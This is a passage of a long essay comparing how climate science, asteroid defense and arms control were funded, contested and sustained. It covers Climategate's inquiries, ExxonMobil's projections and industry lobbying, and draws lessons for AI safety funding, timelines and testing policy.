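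US Senator James Inhofe, who rejected mainstream climate science, asked the Department of Commerce Inspector General (2011) to examine the role of NOAA's scientists. The investigators reviewed all 1,073 emails they had and focused on 289 that involved NOAA, according to the Associated Press (2011).

| Inquiry | Subject | Main finding | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | Honesty, data sharing and information requests | No systematic attempt to mislead | CRU resisted sharing data, and the university helped it do so |
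| Oxburgh, April 2010 | Integrity of the research in 11 CRU papers | No deliberate malpractice | Poor records and too little help from statisticians |
| Russell, July 2010 | Conduct of CRU's scientists | Honesty and rigor "not in doubt" | A consistent lack of openness, and a misleading graph |
| Penn State, February to July 2010 | Four allegations against Mann | No misconduct | He sometimes forwarded unpublished papers without the authors' permission |
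| Commerce Department, February 2011 | NOAA's part in the emails | No improper manipulation of data | Weak handling of information requests |

The American criticism also concerned attitudes to disclosure. A NOAA scientist who had helped lead the 2007 IPCC report told the investigators that she had not searched thoroughly for requested documents, partly because she thought her IPCC work belonged to the IPCC. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee published this account under the heading "Thwarting FOIA" (the Freedom of Information Act).

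### Objections to the inquiries

*The Climategate Inquiries* (Montford, 2010) called the British investigations rushed and one-sided. The university had chosen both panels, and a member of Russell's team had worked there for 18 years. Oxburgh's panel reported that it had selected the 11 papers on the advice of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but according to Montford, the university had selected them and Jones had apparently approved the list. Neither panel gave critics a proper hearing, and Russell's team did not ask the scientists whether they had deleted emails.

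Montford was writing for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which Lawson chaired and which opposed the government's climate policies. But some people on the other side agreed with him. Hans von Storch, a German climate scientist who had resigned as chief editor of Climate Research over the 2003 paper, said the British inquiries swept things under the carpet and "blew an opportunity to restore trust".

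A new House of Commons committee reviewed the university's inquiries in January 2011. According to the UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), the committee found that Oxburgh's task seemed to have changed from judging the science to judging the scientists, and that Russell had not fully investigated the deletions. The committee had only the vice-chancellor's word that the emails still existed, but it recommended accepting the inquiries' proposals and moving on. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, proposed an amendment with a harsher conclusion, which the committee did not adopt. Climate Audit's *Sci Tech Committee Again* (2011), a post on a leading critic's blog, praised the amendment as an "honest appraisal".

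The procedural objections are strong. The panels' findings would have been harder to dismiss if another institution had chosen the panels and put a qualified critic on each. But no one has to trust the panels about the temperature record, because anyone can run a program whose results match it. The critics' best remaining complaint is about the deletions, for which no such test existed.

### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

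The IPCC's 2007 volume on the effects of climate change wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. This was physically implausible. A glacier 200 meters thick would have to thin by about 7 meters a year to disappear by 2035, and Himalayan glaciers were typically thinning by less than a meter a year.

The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. An older scientific estimate gave the year as 2350, so somebody may have swapped the digits. Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the authors kept it. When an Indian government report contradicted the claim in late 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

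The date appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and not in the summary for governments. Nobody has shown that the authors knew it was wrong. But the error weakened the case for relying on the IPCC more than most of the emails did, because it showed that a false claim could get past hundreds of reviewers if the authors were free to ignore them.

### Repairs

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August that the assessments had been successful overall, but that authors needed to respond properly to reviewers and stop attaching high confidence to vague or poorly supported claims. It also called for a conflict-of-interest policy, a faster way to correct errors and clear labels on sources that had not been peer-reviewed. Lord Turnbull,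 a former head of the British civil service, cited the committee's criticisms in his foreword to Montford's report.

Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, new guidance on uncertainty and an executive committee. It also told authors that magazines are generally not valid scientific sources, a rule that would have applied to the article behind the 2035 glacier date. The reforms addressed the glacier error directly but did less about critics' complaint that a small circle of scientists dominated the reports, since governments still nominated the authors and IPCC officials still chose among them.

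CRU released nearly all its station data in July 2011, a month after Britain's Information Commissioner ordered it to give data to an Oxford physicist. It held back 19 Polish stations because Poland refused permission.

The group Berkeley Earth did more to answer doubts about the temperature record. Its founder, the physicist Richard Muller, had publicly criticized "hide the decline" and suspected that poor weather stations and growing cities had exaggerated the warming. One of his funders was a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil and chemicals businessman who also supported groups that fought climate policy.

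Muller's team used about 39,000 stations, several times as many as CRU, and avoided the adjustments that critics distrusted. If a station moved and its readings suddenly dropped by a degree, other groups estimated the size of the drop and corrected for it. Berkeley Earth instead cut the record in two and treated the pieces as separate stations. In October 2011 it reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to the results of NOAA, NASA and CRU. It also found that the growth of cities had made almost no difference to the global average.

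The following year, Muller said he now thought people had caused almost all the warming. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, rejected its result. Muller's work gave undecided people a better reason to rely on the temperature record, but it could not make committed opponents accept it.

### How long the loss of trust lasted

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of 2,164 American adults in 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. With samples of this size, chance could explain a change of only about 4 points. Trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 8 points.

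The emails probably caused only part of this. About an eighth of adults said the story had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and many of them had already doubted it. Trust in television weather reporters and the news media, who had not written the emails, fell even more than trust in scientists. The country was also in a deep economic slump, which tends to reduce concern about the environment. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that people with conservative or strongly individualistic views accounted for most of the loss of trust in scientists.

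Weather reporters reacted more strongly than the public. In a 2010 survey of 571 weather reporters, about three-quarters had followed the story, and 42% of those said it made them more certain that warming was not happening. Their reaction matters because 56% of Americans trusted weather reporters on the subject, while only 36% trusted the mainstream news media.

Belief in warming returned to 61% by June 2010 and 70% by September 2012, so the overall decline lasted less than three years. An Associated Press poll that December found that 78% of Americans thought temperatures were rising. The increase was largest among people who distrusted scientists, from 47% in 2009 to 61%. The pollsters had asked about trust in what scientists say about the environment, not about science in general, according to Legal Planet's *Attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012). Many of these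 people changed their minds about the climate without coming to trust the scientists, perhaps because of recent heat and drought. The recovery in belief is therefore weak evidence that the inquiries or reforms restored trust.

### When the government is the critic

In December 2009, while the emails were in the news, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles and, later, power plants. Opponents cited the emails in petitions against the finding, which the EPA examined and rejected in 2010. A federal court upheld the finding in 2012.

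By 2025 the EPA wanted to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That July the Energy Department published a report by its Climate Working Group, five researchers whom the energy secretary had chosen for their skepticism about mainstream conclusions. One of them, Ross McKitrick, had co-written a paper that the climate scientist Phil Jones called "garbage" in a July 2004 email. The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the damage would be smaller than most scientists expect. The EPA relied on the report when it proposed the repeal.

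Climate scientists used much the same defenses as they had after Climategate. More than 85 of them published a detailed rebuttal within weeks. In September the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The Energy Department disbanded the group, and a federal judge later ruled that the department had broken the law on open advisory committees.

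These defenses changed the government's argument but not its decision. When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it said it was not relying on the group's report. It argued instead that the law did not authorize such limits, and that limits on vehicles would be futile because they would barely affect the climate. The first lawsuit followed within days, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal.

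In July about 20 states and several environmental groups asked the court to pause the case. They said the EPA had replaced its analysis with one based on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, calls this complaint trivial and a delaying tactic. It may help delay the case, but critics made the same complaint about CRU, with justification. In September the EPA moved to repeal more greenhouse gas rules, and Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reported that it was still unclear whether the courts would approve a full retreat.

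Jones's critics in 2009 could demand his data and damage his reputation, but they could not close his unit. The Trump administration had more power over climate research. In April 2025 it dismissed the roughly 400 volunteers writing the next national climate assessment, and it proposed deep cuts to NOAA's research. Scientists can answer criticism with better evidence, but they cannot replace lost funding that way.

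Independent teams offer some protection, since CRU depends on British institutions and Berkeley Earth on private donors. But Jones told the House of Commons committee that the temperature groups use many of the same readings, even though they process their data separately. Many of those readings come from NOAA's public archive, where Russell's team also got much of its data. If NOAA stopped updating that archive, all of these temperature records would suffer, including CRU's.

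## Natural hazards and risks that industries produce

Some of the many companies that profit from fossil fuels had been contesting climate science for twenty years by the time of Climategate. Astronomers who study asteroids don't face companies that hire publicists to exploit their mistakes, because nobody profits from an impact.

An asteroid impact is a natural hazard, a danger that exists whatever people do. Climate change is an industry-produced risk, a danger created by a profitable activity whose owners can resist research or rules that would cost them money. Governments create the danger from nuclear weapons, though laboratories and contractors also earn income from the weapons. AI is closer to climate change because private companies build most advanced systems. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age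 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | Asteroids | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the danger | Nobody | Fuel companies and everyone who burns their products | A few governments | Mainly a few companies |
| Who loses from prevention | Programs competing for the same money | Fuel producers, heavy industry and their customers | Armed forces, weapons laboratories and contractors | Developers, investors and people waiting for the benefits |
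| Yearly risk | Fixed | Growing while emissions continue | Rises and falls with arsenals and crises | Probably growing as systems become more capable |
| Is the frequency known? | Roughly | No, but physics predicts the average warming | No | No |
| Who employs the experts | Universities and space agencies | Mostly universities and government agencies | Governments, weapons laboratories and universities | AI companies, nonprofits and universities |

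### Is asteroid defense a poor model for AI safety?

Asteroid astronomers had three advantages that AI safety researchers lack. They faced no organized opponent, the hazard did not grow while they worked, and they could estimate from past impacts how often to expect another. If the astronomers succeeded because of these advantages, AI safety researchers have little to learn from their example.

An organized opponent may matter more for rules than for research budgets. Astronomers had none, and officials who resisted the asteroid search, such as those at NASA in 2002, wanted to spend the money on something else. Yet the search was still getting less than $4 million a year in 2009, while federal climate research got well over a billion, even though some of the world's largest companies opposed limits on emissions.

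Astronomers benefited more from the fact that the yearly risk of an asteroid impact was fixed. If a danger has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance over 30 years is about 3%, spread evenly over the period. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% but grows by 10% a year, the chance over 30 years is about 15%, and roughly two-thirds of the risk falls in the last ten years. The growth rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured one for AI. Astronomers lost very little by reaching their one-kilometer goal two years late, but a field with a growing risk can't count on a delay doing so little harm.

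Past impacts give only a rough idea of how often smaller asteroids hit Earth. Estimates of impact frequency agree fairly well for one-kilometer objects but differ by a factor of almost 30 for objects the size of 2024 YR4. Even these estimates are far better than anything available for AI. Climate scientists also had no past frequency for human-caused warming, but they predicted it well because they understood the physics. AI researchers have no theory that good, so they are worse off than both asteroid and climate researchers.

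### The deflection dilemma

The asteroid hazard stays constant only as long as nobody can steer asteroids. Planetary scientist Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who studied asteroids at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that any method of pushing an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto one. They thought aiming an asteroid at Earth would be harder than deflecting one, but not vastly harder.

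Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometer wide whose orbits crossed Earth's. Only about one a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could make the best candidate, 1991 OA, hit in 2070. But Sagan and Ostro believed there were about 2,000 such asteroids. If a survey meant to protect Earth found them all, it would also reveal 20 times as many opportunities to use one as a weapon, or about one every five years.

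Sagan and Ostro put the natural chance of an impact that would wreck civilization at about 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. Even a perfect deflection system would make people safer only if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause such an impact was lower than that. They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher, and mentioned dictators, religious fanatics and careless technicians. They supported searching for asteroids, which was cheap, but wanted to develop deflection only after someone found a threatening one, probably decades before it would hit.

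Their argument is now stronger for large asteroids, because astronomers have found about 95% of those over a kilometer wide and none of them is on course to hit Earth. The remaining natural risk is about 1 in 120,000 per century, so a deflection system would remove much less danger. The argument is weaker for 140-meter asteroids, most of which are still undiscovered. They hit far more often and could devastate a region, but could not end civilization.

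Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view. One good reason not to worry is that a government with enough nuclear weapons to steer an asteroid could use them on its enemy within an hour, while the asteroid would take years to arrive and other countries might see it coming. Sagan and Ostro accepted that rivals might notice, but doubted anyone would pay to watch for explosions 300 million kilometers away. They also argued that steering an asteroid into Earth is the only way a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy civilization. This would appeal only to someone who controlled a space program and wanted to kill nearly everyone. Such a person is very unlikely, but the 1 in 500,000 annual risk is also very small.

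NASA tested asteroid deflection in 2022 without waiting for a threatening asteroid. The test, DART, crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid instead of using a bomb. Sagan and Ostro had said their argument also applied to this method, though they did not expect the method to be both powerful enough and available soon.

Asteroid defense also had supporters with something to gain. After the Cold War, weapons laboratories faced shrinking budgets, and some of their staff were keen on nuclear deflection. Sagan and Ostro complained that a three-day Los Alamos workshop on intercepting asteroids included no clear statement that the technology might be dangerous. Time reported suspicions that some people were using the threat as an excuse to revive their jobs. AI developers who say they must build powerful systems to learn how to make them safe face a similar objection, and they have far more money at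 stake.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Exxon started its own carbon dioxide research in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known temperature projection that the company's scientists reported in internal memos and published papers between 1977 and 2003, and compares them with observed temperatures.

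Each projection got a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. If the no-warming prediction is off by 0.6°C and the projection is off by 0.2°C, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67%. A perfect projection scores 100%.

| | Company scientists | Academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16 | 18 |
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20°C (±0.04) | 0.19°C (±0.03) |
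| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

Between 63% and 83% of the company's projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on how the researchers counted them. Its scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

The company's executives told the public something else. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good." A 1982 Exxon projection had put the difference at 1.3°C. Each doubling of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same warming, and going from 450 to 600 is 0.415 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so Exxon's figure implies about 3.1°C per doubling, close to today's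 central estimate of about 3°C.

ExxonMobil replied that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them*. It said its research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and public. It also said people who talk about what "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and accused Naomi Oreskes of a conflict of interest because she had consulted for a law firm that is suing oil companies. The law firm said it had paid her for three and a half hours of work in 2017.

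The reply makes a fair point about secrecy, since five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers and academics helped develop most of the company's models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in stating that the company chose not to disclose its findings. But the reply does not explain why executives kept disparaging models that agreed with their own scientists' work. Oreskes's consulting is a reason to check the analysis, and anyone can, because the documents are in public archives.

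The courts have not settled whether ExxonMobil broke the law. The company won a 2019 case in New York that accused it of making misleading statements about climate change. Cities, counties and states have filed other suits, and none had reached trial before the Supreme Court heard arguments in one of them on October 5, 2026 (Inside Climate News, *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*). The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). ExxonMobil argues that state courts should not set climate policy (Fortune, 2026), and the Trump administration supports the company.

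### Doubt about the science and fear of the cost

Companies also worked together through the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers set up in June 1989, a year after James Hansen's Senate testimony. It grew from 16 members to 79 in two years. Oil and gas organizations were only about 15% of its members on average, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up almost half. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) describes how the coalition disputed climate science, paid for economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied politicians.

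Disputing the science eventually stopped working for the Global Climate Coalition. In December 1995 the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. That month, the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal memo that nearly all the skeptics' scientific arguments were false. The coalition still joined in publicly accusing Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter behind the IPCC's finding, of removing mentions of uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended Santer, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October.

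Arguments about cost worked better. In 1997 the coalition and several trade associations started a $13 million publicity campaign warning that a climate treaty would raise gasoline prices and exempt developing countries. A study the coalition commissioned the next year put the cost at $2,700 for a family of four. An economist who worked on several such studies later said that the cost of doing nothing was deliberately not fully examined.

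The coalition also helped win votes for the Senate's 95–0 resolution against such a treaty, although the unanimous vote suggests that many senators needed little persuading. According to June 2001 notes for White House staff who were meeting the coalition, the president had rejected the Kyoto treaty "in part, based on input from you." That may have been flattery, but the coalition got the outcome it wanted and closed within a year.

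All this was cheap. Brulle found $8.3 million in recorded spending by the coalition from 1994 to 2001, though that excludes its members' own spending. The coalition also had little reason to oppose climate research, since it could cite the need for more research to justify waiting. Better evidence helped scientists like Santer defend their findings, but it could not determine how much voters should pay for gasoline. The EPA's case for repealing its endangerment finding similarly shifted away from the science.

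### When the developers pay for the safety research

Leading AI companies publicly warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they carry out or pay for much of the research on preventing one. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, and said that no single organization could ensure that advanced AI is safe.

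The companies also try to influence the rules, but they disagree about what the rules should be. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. The next month Anthropic endorsed a California bill requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. By contrast, the Global Climate Coalition kept its members together for seven years before BP left.

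Company involvement helps because developers can study a model before its release, see how millions of people use it and afford the computing power for large experiments. The experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about companies' motives, but the study also stresses the value of company data and staff. Exxon's record also supports company involvement. Its scientists were about as accurate as academics, and Ed Garvey, who worked on its carbon dioxide research, told Scientific American that the company never tried to steer his team.

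But accurate research did not change what Exxon's executives said, and the company ended Garvey's project after a few years. A policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said much of the evidence on AI comes from companies with business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust." A company can create that impression without faking anything, by running several tests and publishing only the most favorable result. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous flaw in a model. If the company runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one misses the flaw, leaving a clean result to publish, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

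Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. Meta's joint studies with academics on the 2020 election used a much stricter test. In one, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6%, which the researchers treated as not significant, although it would have passed the looser test. The stricter test was better, but using it mainly for possible harms makes a product look safer than it is.

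Funding outside researchers does not fully solve this problem. A company can support honest scientists whose methods happen to suit it, and their careers will advance faster than their critics'. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that these papers were cited more and were more insular, but it covered AI research in general, and the papers may be cited more because better-funded work is better. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes companies for favoring alignment and testing before release over problems that appear after release, such as bias. That emphasis is mostly welcome to people worried about losing control of advanced AI.

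A promise to stop tests a company's sincerity more than admitting a danger does. In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strong action on AI, and several reviewers share its views, so its grades for the companies (none above a C+) deserve some caution. The changes to the commitments are more concrete than the grades, and they suggest that a company that admits a danger will not necessarily make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

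Some funding comes from outside the industry. The research nonprofit FAR.AI received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, four times OpenAI's grant, with philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). The Schmidt money came from a former head of Google, so even this funding is not entirely separate from the industry.

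Outsiders also need access to the data or systems they are checking. Muir Russell's team could test the CRU temperature record in two days because the station readings were public. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the company allows it. The French developer Mistral told Axios that models anyone can download and examine limit the power of a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Such models make independent research easier, but a developer cannot recall downloaded copies if researchers later find something dangerous.

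*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a longtime climate advocate, argues that AI may be easier to control than emissions because only a handful of companies matter, rather than billions of emitters. That should make rules easier to enforce. But a government judging whether a new model is safe may depend on those same companies for the data and for many of the people who understand it.

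## Which methods would work for AI safety if transformative AI is delayed

Most of the methods that sustained asteroid, climate and arms control work are worth copying only if transformative AI takes decades, and in late 2026 many of the people building AI expect it much sooner. An office that takes ten years to build, or a record that becomes useful after twenty, would do little good if transformative AI arrived in 2029.

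### Forecasts from 2028 to 2065

Forecasters usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November another founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, according to Digg.

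Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation, that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself.

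A panel of AI experts gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

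| By | Experts' forecast if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 80%. It is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. On these figures, the overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This makes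 an early arrival of transformative AI more likely than the panel's median suggests, but 18 months of fast progress can't rule out a long stall. *AI timelines and strategies* (Constantin, 2015) counted roughly 15 years between past AI booms, each of which relied on a few techniques that eventually reached their limits.

### Whether to prepare for a delay

Preparing makes sense because some work can't be hurried. A government can double a grant in a month, but inspectors take years to gain experience. Constantin adds that people and institutions disappear between booms, and that the companies leading one boom rarely lead the next. Safety work done only inside today's companies could be lost if those companies disappear.

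The case against building slow institutions now is that money and trained people are scarce. If AGI is near, few people will have a chance to work on its safety, so each of them matters more. If AGI is far off, there will be time to build the institutions later.

If a funder sees a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project could produce results, a dollar for urgent work has a 70% chance of being useful and a dollar for slow work has a 30% chance. To match the urgent work, the slow work must do about 2.3 times as much good when it is useful (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If the chance of early arrival is 90%, it must do 9 times as much. The actual multiples are higher, because urgent research would keep some of its value if AI were delayed.

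Slow work can meet that standard only while it is cheap and few people are doing it. The carbon dioxide record and the Pugwash meetings were cheap. It seems sensible to set aside a few percent of AI safety funding in case of a delay. Some of the methods, such as outside testing, are useful however soon AGI comes.

### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another. The six that expected to give the most in 2026 are below, in millions of dollars.

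| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Not listed |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
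| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |

Coefficient Giving's billion covers other catastrophic risks too, but it is still more than half of the expected total. The funders are also less independent than they appear. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters of FAR.AI, and since 2026 Moskovitz has contributed to both funders.

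Even during the AI boom, one fund has closed and another may be closing. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. A fund that leading AI companies set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million appears to be winding down.

Much of the new funding people hope for depends on AI share prices. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety.

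*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on how investors value AI companies. Investors pay today's prices partly because they expect very capable AI soon, so a long delay would probably shrink the money when it needed to last longer. The Nasdaq stock index fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002. A fall that size would cut the Anthropic founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion, which is still 12 times what the 13 funders expected to give in 2026. AI safety could survive that, but a research group that had hired staff expecting next year's gift might not. Donors could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and giving research groups endowments. A $200 million endowment that spends 4% a year provides $8 million a year more or less permanently.

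Companies also employ many safety researchers. According to Olson, Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company and use its new charitable fund to pay for other things. But these teams last only as long as managers want them. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had announced ten months earlier to work on controlling superhuman AI.

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, without legislation. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

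### Four conditions for borrowing a method

A method from the other three fields is worth copying if it worked there, if people know why it worked, if the reason also applies to AI, and if the work could continue for years after the public lost interest. Few methods meet all four conditions.

| Method | Did it work? | Is the reason known? | Does the reason apply to AI? | Would it survive low interest? | Verdict |
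|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical goals | Partly | Yes | Only to testing | Yes, in a law | Set goals for testing |
| Sponsors with other aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | While the sponsor needs the work | Use, with a second funder |
| Legislative champions | For laws more than money | Partly | Yes | No | Use to pass laws |
| Continuous measurement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if cheap | Start now |
| Permanent office | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only with a law and a budget | Build it |
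| Cross-border networks | For contact | Partly | Partly | Yes | Keep going |
| Warning scales | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Wait |
| Open error correction | Partly | Yes | Where data are public | Yes | Use now |

### Counting tests instead of dangers

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* warns that any numerical goal for AI safety, such as a ban on models above a trillion parameters, would be arbitrary. The 140-meter size threshold for asteroids was fairly arbitrary too, but the search goal still helped keep a space telescope project going. Finding something to count is a greater difficulty for AI safety, because nobody knows how many dangerous flaws a model has, whereas astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist.

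Testers could estimate how many flaws a model has by using the astronomers' method of checking how many new finds are already on the list. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model, and a second team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are on the first team's list. The first team has apparently found 40% of the flaws (12 of 30), so there should be about 100 in total, of which the two teams have found 58. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The results would also go out of date sooner than an asteroid catalog, which stays useful for decades, because the next model will have different flaws.

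A law could more easily set a goal for testing, for example that outsiders must examine 90% of the most powerful models before release. Anyone could then see whether the goal was missed. But it would measure the amount of testing rather than the safety of the models, and an agency under pressure could meet it with quick, shallow tests. The goal would be worth having only if the law also let outside experts judge the quality of the tests.

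### Customers who want reliable software

Many organizations have their own reasons to pay for research that also makes AI safer. A bank wants an AI agent that never exceeds its permissions, a cybersecurity agency wants to know whether a model can break into networks, and an army wants systems that stop when an officer tells them to. They would want these things even if AI hardly improved for twenty years, so they are the most promising source of funding during a long delay.

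Some of this is already happening. AI Forge, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, works with CAISI and pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI. But its latest awards are about $1.5 million for one year, which suits quick experiments better than slow ones. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

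These sponsors would probably neglect dangers that only far more capable systems could pose, much as the Navy neglected research on giant squid. Their money could also make the danger worse, because customers buy more AI when it is reliable, and research on reliability may therefore speed up the development it is meant to make safe. These problems are a good reason to keep some philanthropic money for questions that no customer would pay for, but not to refuse the customers' money.

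### Bills ready for the next scare

At least one lawmaker has tried twice to pass an AI safety bill. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote a bill that would have made developers of the largest models test for catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but in 2025 he signed Wiener's milder bill requiring developers to publish safety plans. As with asteroids and arms control, the second attempt succeeded under different conditions, though in this case the bill had also changed.

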